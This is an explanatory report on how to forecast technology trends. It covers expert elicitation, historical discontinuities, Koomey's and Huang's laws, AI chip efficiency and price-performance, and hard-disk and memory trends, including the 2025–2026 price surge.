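An alternative to extrapolation is expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for a range of likely future costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares the two methods on six energy technologies. It checks the experts' forecasts against actual costs in 2019, along with forecasts generated from various past dates by models based on either time or cumulative production.

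*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research center CMCC, reports that the models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. Meng and colleagues attribute this to widespread policies and to social and market forces that changed the whole energy sector.

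This is a small test that looked at most ten years ahead, and its six results are not independent because the same policies affected several of the technologies at once. The researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts. But the experts' ranges for 2030 were also usually narrower than the models', which suggests overconfidence. Expert opinion can also change considerably within a few years. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that the costs wind specialists expected in 2050 were 50% lower in a 2020 survey than in one from 2015. Experts can be too optimistic as well. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

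Experts may do better if they are asked about a technology's characteristics rather than its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, who ask experts how complex a technology's components are and how much customizing they need, then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. The method is most useful for a new technology, which has no trend to extrapolate.

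### How often trends jump

The random-walk model assumes that shocks follow a normal distribution, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence against this assumption in their cost data. But some technologies have made sudden leaps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched for them in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020).

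AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a metric has been rising by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years in 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14 jumps.

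| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
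| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

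Several of these jumps followed gradual progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that airplanes had been getting faster for years, but did not count toward the transatlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were far faster than ships. Someone who tracked the speed and range of airplanes separately could have predicted the jump. But nuclear weapons relied on newly discovered physics, and the Great Eastern seems to have been built mainly because its engineer wanted a huge ship.

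AI Impacts (2019) found that 32% of the trends it studied had at least one large, robust jump at some point in their history, but the average rate was only about one such jump per trend per thousand years. It treats its counts as a loose upper bound because it did not sample technologies at random. It collected about 90 suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, many of them from Facebook, Quora and personal contacts. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

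The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. British warships had been growing in size roughly hyperbolically, and the Great Eastern's jump shrinks from about 400 years to between 11 and 13 years when measured against a hyperbola.

A threshold of ten or 100 years of progress is far too high for AI. At 49% growth a year, ten years of progress is a 54-fold improvement, so a sudden tenfold gain would not be counted. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition in 2012. The AlexNet comparison used only two years of earlier results. Neither finding rules out a jump big enough to make a forecast wrong.

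The type of metric also seems to matter. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. An overall measure of AI ability may therefore be less prone to jumps than a score on one narrow skill, though six trends is a small sample.

### Exponential or logistic?

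A trend can also break by slowing down. Suppose a measure of performance starts at 1 and doubles every year. The table compares this exponential with two logistic curves that start at the same value and growth rate.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
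| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,700 |

After five years the curves are within about 3% of each other, while a typical yearly shock for transistors was about 24%, so you can't tell from the data whether there is a ceiling, let alone where it is. Even in year ten, when the lower curve has reached half its ceiling, the slowdown is hard to distinguish from bad luck. That curve grew 8.4-fold over the previous four years instead of 16-fold, but with shocks as large as those for transistors, an exponential trend would fall that far short about one time in ten.

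Fitting an S-curve to early data does not solve the problem, because the estimated ceiling depends largely on noise. Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond S-curves* that S-curves forecast technologies about as accurately as a simple ARIMA model, a standard class of statistical models that includes the random walk with drift. They recommend the simpler model.

### Signs that a trend will break

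A change in a trend is hard to predict from the curve alone, so a forecaster has to look at what drives the trend. One sign that a trend will slow is a nearby physical limit. By the 1960s American coal plants were already turning more than 30% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so fewer than two further doublings were possible. Dennard scaling ended at a physical limit in the mid-2000s, and hard disks reached another soon afterwards. But supposed limits can be wrong. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but the material in the table of jumps superconducts at more than 90.

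Another sign that a trend may slow is that one of its inputs is running out. When Moore predicted a slowdown in 1975, chips had little wasted space left to eliminate. Money can run out too. If a project takes 1% of the available budget and its cost grows fivefold a year, it will need the whole budget in less than three years.

A trend can also appear to break because the metric has changed. Feldman and colleagues put the cost of a household solar system in early 2020 at $2.71 per watt, but their previous cost model would have given $2.47. Comparing the new figure with an earlier year's figure from the previous model would hide part of the decline. They avoided this by calculating the 2019 and 2020 costs with both models, and the cost fell under both.

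## How fast do chips gain speed per dollar and per watt?

The forecasts for AI chips in the last two sections assumed that computing power per dollar grows 49% a year, a rate based on three years of sales. Other published growth rates for AI chips range from about 30% to 138% a year, mostly because they differ in whether they measure speed alone, speed per dollar or speed per watt, and in whether they cover one number format or several. Until the early 2000s, the choice between speed, speed per dollar and speed per watt mattered less because shrinking transistors improved speed, cost and energy use together.

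### Dennard scaling

In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. A transistor is a switch. Voltage on its control terminal, the gate, lets current flow, and a chip computes by charging and discharging gates and the wires between them. Shrinking has these effects:

- Length and width both fall by k, so k² times as many transistors fit in the same area.
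- Capacitance, the charge stored per volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance C falls by k.
- Current also falls by k. The charge that has to move is capacitance times voltage, which falls by k². Moving 1/k² of the charge with 1/k of the current takes 1/k of the time, so the chip's clock can run k times faster.
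- Each switch uses energy proportional to CV², which falls by k³. With k times as many switches per second, power per transistor falls by k².

The same area now holds k² times as many transistors, each using 1/k² of the power, so power per unit area stays constant. The chip is therefore faster and does more without running hotter.

The scheme depends on lowering the voltage, and that became impossible. A transistor switches on when the gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, some current still flows, falling exponentially with the gate voltage at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers had to lower the threshold too, and each cut of about 100 millivolts multiplied the leakage through switched-off transistors by roughly ten. The insulator under the gate had also become a few atoms thick,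 so current leaked through it as well. Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts to about 1 by the mid-2000s, and they more or less stayed there.

The table shows what one generation of shrinking does with k = 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors per unit area.

| Quantity | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times faster | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
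| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

If clock speed rises while voltage stays fixed, each new generation of chips produces twice as much heat per square millimeter. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat rises by 40% unless part of the chip sits idle. Manufacturers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds and put several processor cores on each chip instead. Extra cores help only when programmers can split a job into parts that run at the same time. The Chip Letter, a chip industry newsletter, notes that speed on tasks that can't be split has lagged behind the old exponential trend for more than a decade.

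AI was well placed for this change because most of its arithmetic is multiplying large matrices, which splits easily into thousands of independent multiplications. Graphics processors (GPUs) already worked that way, and Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, later added circuits that do only matrix arithmetic. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, shows that transistor counts on ordinary processors had also fallen behind a doubling every two years by 2025.

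### Koomey's law

Dennard's rules describe single transistors. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) measured whole computers, from ENIAC in 1946 to the machines of 2009. It divided the number of computations each machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. This ratio doubled every 1.57 years, a trillionfold gain over the period, and the trend became known as Koomey's law.

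The trend is older than Dennard scaling. Between 1946 and 1958, when computers ran on vacuum tubes, their energy efficiency doubled every 1.35 years. Heat made tubes fail, so designers had a strong reason to cut power. The smaller tubes and lower currents that made machines faster also saved electricity. Progress slowed when computers switched to separately packaged transistors, then sped up again with chips.

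The energy efficiency of computing doubled every 1.57 years on average up to 2009, a period that includes some slow years at the end. Many accounts mistakenly give this as the doubling time until 2000. Koomey went back to the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. Figures from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 match this slower rate almost exactly. At this rate, efficiency improves 14-fold in a decade, compared with 83-fold when it doubles every 1.57 years.

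Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which he dates to about 2000, while The Chip Letter dates it to about 2006. Both dates could be right if efficiency suffered first, while manufacturers kept raising clock speeds for a few more years by letting chips run hotter. A recent slowdown can be hard to see in a long data series. Nine slow years barely moved a regression line fitted to 63 years of data, and in 2011 Koomey and colleagues expected efficiency to keep doubling every year and a half. By 2016 that forecast would have been too high by a factor of about four.

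Efficiency in typical use is a better measure than peak efficiency for a laptop, which is idle most of the time. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD found that typical-use efficiency improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016, because computers came to draw less power when idle. Peak efficiency matters more for AI chips in data centers because they spend much more of their time working.

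### How efficient AI chips are becoming

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026) that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate efficiency doubles every 2.1 years, but the overview gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29% a year. The 2.7 is probably a mistake, because Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) pairs 40% with doubling every two years. Still, the overview also says that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much per watt as its A100 of 2020. That works out at 32% a year, so the lower rate can't be ruled out.

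*Trends in Energy Estimates for Computing in AI/Machine Learning Accelerators* (Shankar and Reuther, 2022) compares AI chips from 2012 to 2022. The least efficient used 27 times as much energy per 16-bit operation as the most efficient. As a rough check, efficiency growing 40% a year would increase 29-fold in ten years. Shankar and Reuther also found that energy per operation is higher for a server than for a chip, and higher still for a rack, because memory, networking and other components use power too.

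*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher estimate. It tracks Nvidia's fastest data-center chip of each year from 2007 and finds that 16-bit speed per watt grew 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. By coincidence, Koomey's law has the same doubling time. The estimate is higher than Epoch AI's partly because it follows one company's best chips, while Epoch's database covers several vendors.

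In August 2026, AMD claimed an even faster pace. It estimated a fourfold gain in the efficiency of its AI racks, more than double what the historical trend predicted for that point. This is AMD's estimate of progress toward its own target, and it includes gains from software and system design as well as chips.

This progress does not automatically carry over to other kinds of computing. The most efficient supercomputer in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026), a ranking that requires 64-bit arithmetic, performed 73 billion operations per second per watt. It also led the previous list. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, reaches a peak of 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt at 16 bits, about 19 times as many.

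### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a floor under the energy cost of ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum of heat:

E = kT ln 2

In this formula, k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At peak speed, an H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, or 250 million times the minimum.

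The real room for improvement is smaller, because an operation erases more than one bit. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping a 16-bit result loses at least 16 bits, and the circuit also erases many intermediate results. A single transistor has even less room to improve, since Shankar and Reuther's lowest estimate for one switch is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 730 times the Landauer limit. Random thermal motion would keep flipping a switch that used only the Landauer minimum. If reliable switching takes about 40kT, there is room for a 13-fold improvement.

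| Basis for the estimate | Room left | Doublings | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, if an operation erases 16 bits | 16 million-fold | 24 | 49 |
| H100, if an operation erases 1,000 bits | 250,000-fold | 18 | 37 |
| One transistor, down to the Landauer limit | 730-fold | 9.5 | 20 |
| One transistor, down to 40kT | 13-fold | 3.7 | 8 |

The rows differ so much because a chip uses the energy of several hundred thousand transistor switches on each 16-bit operation, much of it to move data and charge wires. Designers can keep reducing that number after transistors stop improving. An older estimate falls between the extremes. Koomey and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 calculation that efficiency could improve by a factor of 10¹¹. Computers had achieved a factor of 40,000 of that gain by 2009. If efficiency has doubled every 2.6 years since, a factor of about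 27,000 remains.

The Landauer limit therefore doesn't constrain forecasts for the next ten years, though the limits of transistors may. It also applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which erases almost nothing, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a competitive one.

### Huang's law

In 2018 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference that his company's GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules 25-fold in five years. He said Moore's law gave only a tenfold gain over that time, so "there's a new law going on". The tenfold figure assumes the popular version of Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, while Moore's own two-year doubling gives less than sixfold. Huang's 25-fold figure was also for molecular simulation rather than AI.

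The magazine *IEEE Spectrum* coined the name "Huang's law" in its report on the 2018 talk. A 2020 *Wall Street Journal* column, quoted in The Chip Letter, later applied the name to AI chips, which it said more than double in performance every two years. The same column reported a much faster rate, a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020, which is a doubling every 11 months. According to Merritt's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, Nvidia's version is that GPUs double their AI performance every year.

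Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the causes of the gain in how fast a single chip runs trained AI models. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt) reports his figures for a thousandfold gain over a decade, and Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends them to a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years.

| Source of the gain | Over ten years | Over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16-fold | 32-fold |
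| More complex instructions | 12.5-fold | 12.5-fold |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5-fold | 3-fold |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Larger chips | not counted | 2-fold |
| Product | 1,000-fold | 4,800-fold |

The largest factor comes from representing numbers with fewer bits, first 32, then 16, 8 and now 4. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. AI models tolerate the loss of precision well. Without this 16-fold gain, the decade's thousandfold improvement would have been 63-fold, or 51% a year.

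The gain from sparsity should also be discounted, because sparsity doubles speed only if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero, which a developer has to arrange. Without the gains from number formats and sparsity, speed rose 31-fold in ten years, doubling every two years. That is the pace of Moore's law, but transistors themselves contributed little of the gain, since better manufacturing alone added about 10% a year.

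Several of these sources of improvement are nearly used up. According to Epoch AI's overview, developers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, and a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more. Gains from complex instructions are also close to their limit. In Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times the energy of a simple multiply-and-add. An instruction that multiplies whole matrices does much more arithmetic for each fetch and decode, which cuts this overhead to 16% to 22% of the arithmetic's energy, so removing the rest would save less than a fifth of the total.

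Dally expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. At 40% a year, that would take about seven years.

Some of the gain in speed also came from using more power. Dally puts the 12-year gain in efficiency at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, so the newest chip draws about four times as much power as the oldest. If the 32-fold gain from number formats applies equally to efficiency, the remaining gain is 39-fold, or 36% a year. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 40%, which suggests that the two sources' estimates differ mainly because of how they treat number formats.

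### Speed at a fixed number format

Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked each number format separately. They fitted exponentials to the peak speeds Nvidia specifies for 102 of its data-center GPUs, released between 2007 and 2025. Across all the chips, speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits. Scientists need 64-bit arithmetic for simulations, but AI does not. At 64 bits, speed doubled every 2.05 years for chips with many 64-bit units and every 3.79 years for the others.

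| Yearly growth | Fastest chip of each year | All 102 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 69% | 62% |
| Speed at 32 bits | 58% | 51% |
| Launch price | 23% | 15% |
| Rated power | 9% | 5% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 38% | 41% |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55% | 55% |

The result at 64 bits is weak partly because Nvidia has chosen to use the chip space for AI arithmetic instead. The 64-bit speed of its fastest chips has been falling since 2022. AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64 bits, but only 1.12 times as fast at 16 bits.

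Del Sozzo and colleagues use these results to argue that Huang's law overstates the rate of progress by nearly a factor of two. Nvidia's 2024 version of the law compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. The fastest growth Del Sozzo and colleagues found in any format was 73% a year, for 16-bit operations with sparsity. They object mainly to using the law for forecasts, since number formats can't keep shrinking.

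The objection is sound, though part of the gap comes from the choice of chips. Moving the B200 to 16 bits cuts its speed to about a quarter, and leaving out sparsity halves it again. The gain over the P100 is then about 130-fold, or 84% a year, which is still faster than the general trend. For a company that runs its models at 4 bits, the thousandfold gain was also mostly real, but it won't happen again.

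The same criticism applies, less strongly, to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for the early years, because those chips did 16-bit work at 32-bit speed. Support for 16 bits and then for matrix arithmetic made the top chips about ten times faster. A tenfold gain spread over 18 years adds 14% a year, and without it the 69% in the table would be 48%. Their 32-bit series also includes a format called TF32, which has only 19 bits. The rates describe the past fairly, but they include gains that chipmakers can make only once.

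Speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed per watt, because prices rose faster than power. If both trends continue, a dollar's worth of new chips will need about 9% less electricity each year. Epoch AI's overview, however, finds that efficiency and cost-effectiveness have improved at about the same rate, leaving watts per dollar roughly flat. Over ten years, this difference changes the forecast of how much electricity a given AI budget will need by a factor of 2.5. The price data are weaker than the power data, because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its best chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their per-dollar analysis.

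### What buyers get for a dollar

Computing power per dollar for AI chips grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, according to a 2026 Epoch AI analysis of sales. The estimate comes from an exponential fit and has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total computing power of all the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still lists 49% as the current rate.

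The growth was uneven. The table gives averages calculated from Epoch AI's sales figures, scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which replaced the H100.

| Quarter | Computing power per dollar | GB200 and GB300, share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Late 2023 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Spring 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
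| Late 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Spring 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Late 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The twelve quarters of data therefore include only one change of chip generation. Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling the quarters, which doesn't measure how much the jump varies between generations, so the true uncertainty is larger.

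The 49% also depends on how the trend is estimated. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk method uses only the first and last values, 0.92 and 2.32, which are two and three-quarter years apart, and gives growth of 40% a year.

Earlier estimates were mostly between 30% and 40% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Epoch AI's previous work found 30% annual growth in performance per dollar at 16 bits. Epoch AI's overview still gives a doubling time of 2.5 years for performance per dollar across chip generations, or 32% a year. The new series covers a shorter period than the older ones and differs from them in several other ways.

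The series weights chips by sales, so it shows what the average dollar bought. If every model counted equally, a chip that hardly anyone bought would affect the trend as much as the H100. Weighting by sales also makes the series jumpier, because buyers move to a new generation within a few quarters.

The new series also adjusts for number format. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score for both. This assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's B300, the GPU in the GB300, is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Its adjusted score is therefore about one and a half times as high at 4 bits. Epoch AI says the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which fits the 4-bit figure. Scoring the GB300 at 8 bits instead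 would lower the growth between the first and last quarters from 40% a year to about 30%.

The last difference between the estimates is the prices they use. Many older estimates use launch prices, while Epoch AI estimated what buyers paid. It estimates that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, a gain in speed per dollar that launch prices would miss. For Google and Amazon, which make chips for their own use, it counts only what they pay their manufacturing partners. This makes their chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer, but the two named Google and Amazon models made up only 5% of spending in the last quarter, so the effect on the trend is probably small.

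For a forecast of a year or two, the timing of the next chip generation matters more than any of these averages. Over ten years, the choice of rate matters a lot, because 32% a year gives a 16-fold improvement and 49% gives 54-fold. Farmer and Lafond found that longer histories usually forecast better, which favors the rates of 30% to 40% a year from the longer series. Even those rates include the one-time gains from 16-bit and matrix hardware.

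All these rates describe peak speeds, which real workloads seldom reach. A chip often waits for data from other chips or from memory, whose bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed. Newer systems also move data faster, which the peak figures don't include. Epoch AI's research listing, *AI chips*, reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

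## Have storage, memory and bandwidth kept pace?

An AI chip may have to wait for data from a hard disk, a flash drive, a network or the memory chips beside the processor. Each has its own growth trend, and most have grown more slowly than the speed of AI chips. Hard disks fell behind about five years after their trend was named.

### Kryder's law

A hard disk stores bits as magnetized spots on a spinning platter, so engineers track its areal density, the number of bits per square inch. Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*, a 2005 profile of Mark Kryder, the chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, reported that density had grown from 2,000 bits in 1956 to 110 billion. The last thousandfold increase had taken 15 years. That is a doubling every 18 months, the same rate as the popular version of Moore's law, though the magazine called Moore's law "a snail's pace" by comparison. Average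 growth was slower over the longer period from 1956 to 2014, at 41% a year according to StorageNewsletter, or a doubling every two years.

Kryder himself assumed growth of 40% a year in his forecasts. In a talk, *Seventy Years of Disk Drives*, Kryder (2006) predicted a density of 14 terabits per square inch by 2020. Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, projected that a drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold about 40 terabytes (TB) and cost about $40 in 2020.

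| What Kryder forecast | Year of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drive with 1 terabit per square inch | 2005 | About 2011 | 2014 |
| Terabits per square inch in 2014 | 2006 | 2 | About 1 |
| Terabits per square inch in 2020 | 2006 | 14 | Less than 2 |
| Capacity of a two-disk, 2.5-inch drive in 2020 | 2009 | 40 TB | About 2 TB |
| Price per terabyte in 2020 | 2009 | About $1 | Still about $30 in 2025 |

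The price forecast was the furthest off. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (Zyga, 2009) reports that a typical 500-gigabyte drive cost about $100 in 2009, or $200 a terabyte. To reach $1 a terabyte by 2020, prices had to fall 38% a year. They actually fell about 11% a year up to 2025.

Kryder and Kim's main question, though, was whether any rival could beat disks on cost per terabyte by 2020. Assuming 40% growth for disks, they concluded that this would be hard, and that conclusion held up. Flash memory, which stores bits as electric charge and has no moving parts, cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as disk in 2009. It still cost four to five times as much in September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Expect HDD, SSD shortages as AI rewrites the rules of storage hierarchy* (2025).

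### Why disk density slowed

The physical problem is heat. A bit is a patch of many tiny magnetic grains, and the number of grains has to stay about the same or the signal drowns in noise. Smaller bits therefore need smaller grains. The average time before heat flips a grain is

τ = (1/f₀) × e^(KV/k_BT)

where K is how strongly the material resists flipping, V is the grain's volume, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and f₀ is the rate at which thermal motion "tries" to flip it, typically around a billion times a second. If KV/k_BT is 60, a grain lasts for billions of years. Halve its volume and it lasts about three hours.

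A material with a higher K allows smaller grains, but then the drive's write head is too weak to magnetize them. Heat-assisted magnetic recording gets around this with a laser that warms each spot just before writing, making it easier to magnetize, after which the spot cools. Kryder expected this technique to allow ten times the density of the existing method.

In his 2006 talk, he also predicted that the existing method would reach its limit at about 1 terabit per square inch, around 2012, and disks did stall near that point. But he was wrong about when the replacement would arrive. He expected heat-assisted drives by 2014, and a 2008 Seagate roadmap, reproduced by storage engineer David Rosenthal in DSHR's Blog (2016), showed them arriving in 2009. Seagate began shipping them in quantity only in early 2025, according to the blog's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*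 (2026). In the meantime, density growth had dropped to around 11% a year, a doubling every 6.6 years.

DSHR's Blog dates the slowdown to 2010, before the 2011 floods in Thailand shut disk factories and pushed up prices. By 2014 a byte of disk cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. That trend would have cut the cost four- to eightfold in those four years, so the actual cost had hardly fallen.

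The number of competitors also fell. Over 200 companies have made hard disks since 1956, and only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba remain. This may have weakened the pressure to improve, but it probably didn't start the slowdown, because the last two large mergers closed in 2011 and 2012. Slow progress and rising development costs also give companies a reason to merge.

Kryder and Kim expected flash memory to hit technical limits before 2020, according to Zyga's report on their study. Manufacturers instead stacked the memory cells in layers, and density has grown about 30% a year since 2010. By 2025 it had grown roughly 50-fold, compared with fivefold for disks, but flash's price disadvantage had only about halved. This is probably because each extra layer adds manufacturing steps, so a denser chip also costs more to make.

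Laboratory results would have predicted disk density better than the trend line did. *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) reports IBM data showing that researchers had demonstrated the density of 2025 disk products by 2012. For tape, the gap between demonstration and product was 16 years. If a forecaster sees no working demonstration of a density today, there is little reason to expect it in products within a few years.

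### Prices went up in 2025 and 2026

The price of storage depends on two quantities:

price per bit = price per unit area ÷ bits per unit area

Technology determines the number of bits per unit area, which a surge in demand can't reduce. But the price per unit area includes the manufacturer's margin, which can jump in a shortage.

AI caused such a shortage. In September 2025 Western Digital told customers it was raising the price of all its hard disks, and waiting times for large data-center drives passed a year. Shortages of memory chips and flash followed.

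| Product | Period | Price multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM, average of all sales | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4.5 |
| 32-gigabyte DDR5 memory kit, retail | September 2025 to September 2026 | 4.6 |
| 2 TB solid-state (flash) drive, retail | September 2025 to September 2026 | 2.4 |
| 4 TB hard disk, retail | 2025 to 2026 | 2.0 |

The first row comes from TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, which reports that DRAM revenue rose 369% while shipments rose about 4%. Some of the increase may reflect a shift toward expensive types of memory. But *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) gives the retail figure, which is almost the same and is for an unchanged product. The hard disk's price rose from about $120 to $240, according to Engadget's *The rise in drive prices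 is being driven by AI*.

Density kept improving over the same period. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate CCO says storage price hikes are ‘the new normal’* reports that Seagate's largest drive grew from 32 TB to 44 TB between 2025 and early 2026. Measured by price per terabyte alone, the average rate of progress over the 17 years since 2009 fell from about 11% a year to 7%, even though no technology got worse.

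Glenn K. Lockwood, who writes about data-center storage, blames the shortage on manufacturers' earlier caution. Memory and flash makers had a glut after the pandemic, so they didn't build new factories. Disk makers didn't expand either, because they expected flash to take their market. When AI demand arrived, DRAM makers gave priority to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, which left less capacity for ordinary memory. New flash factories won't open until late 2027 or early 2028.

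Prices may stop rising before then. In early October 2026 the research firm TrendForce still expected flash contract prices to rise 15% to 20% that quarter (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). A month later, Han (2026) reported in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* that flash suppliers could no longer raise prices. By 25 November TrendForce was forecasting that flash prices would fall from the second quarter of 2027 and that DRAM prices might level off in the second half of that year (金融界, *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓*, 2026). Farmer and Lafond's forecasting model treats every price shock as permanent, which is probably wrong for a shortage.

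The shortage greatly affects AI budgets while it lasts. TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (August 2026) that memory and flash would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending that year. Epoch AI's estimate that computing power per dollar grows 49% a year only runs through the end of 2025, before most of the price rise, so it may overstate what a data-center budget bought in 2026.

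### Nielsen's and Edholm's laws

Home internet connections have followed their trend better than disks have. Jakob Nielsen, a web usability consultant, proposed in 1998 that a high-end home user's connection speed grows 50% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. He based this on his own connections, starting with a 300-bit-per-second modem in 1984. Extending his trend gives about 2 gigabits per second for 2023, and Google Fiber started selling 8-gigabit home connections in parts of the United States that year. Nielsen's law has therefore held for the fastest connections on sale. This doesn't show that it holds for average speeds, which depend on where companies lay fiber and what people will pay for.

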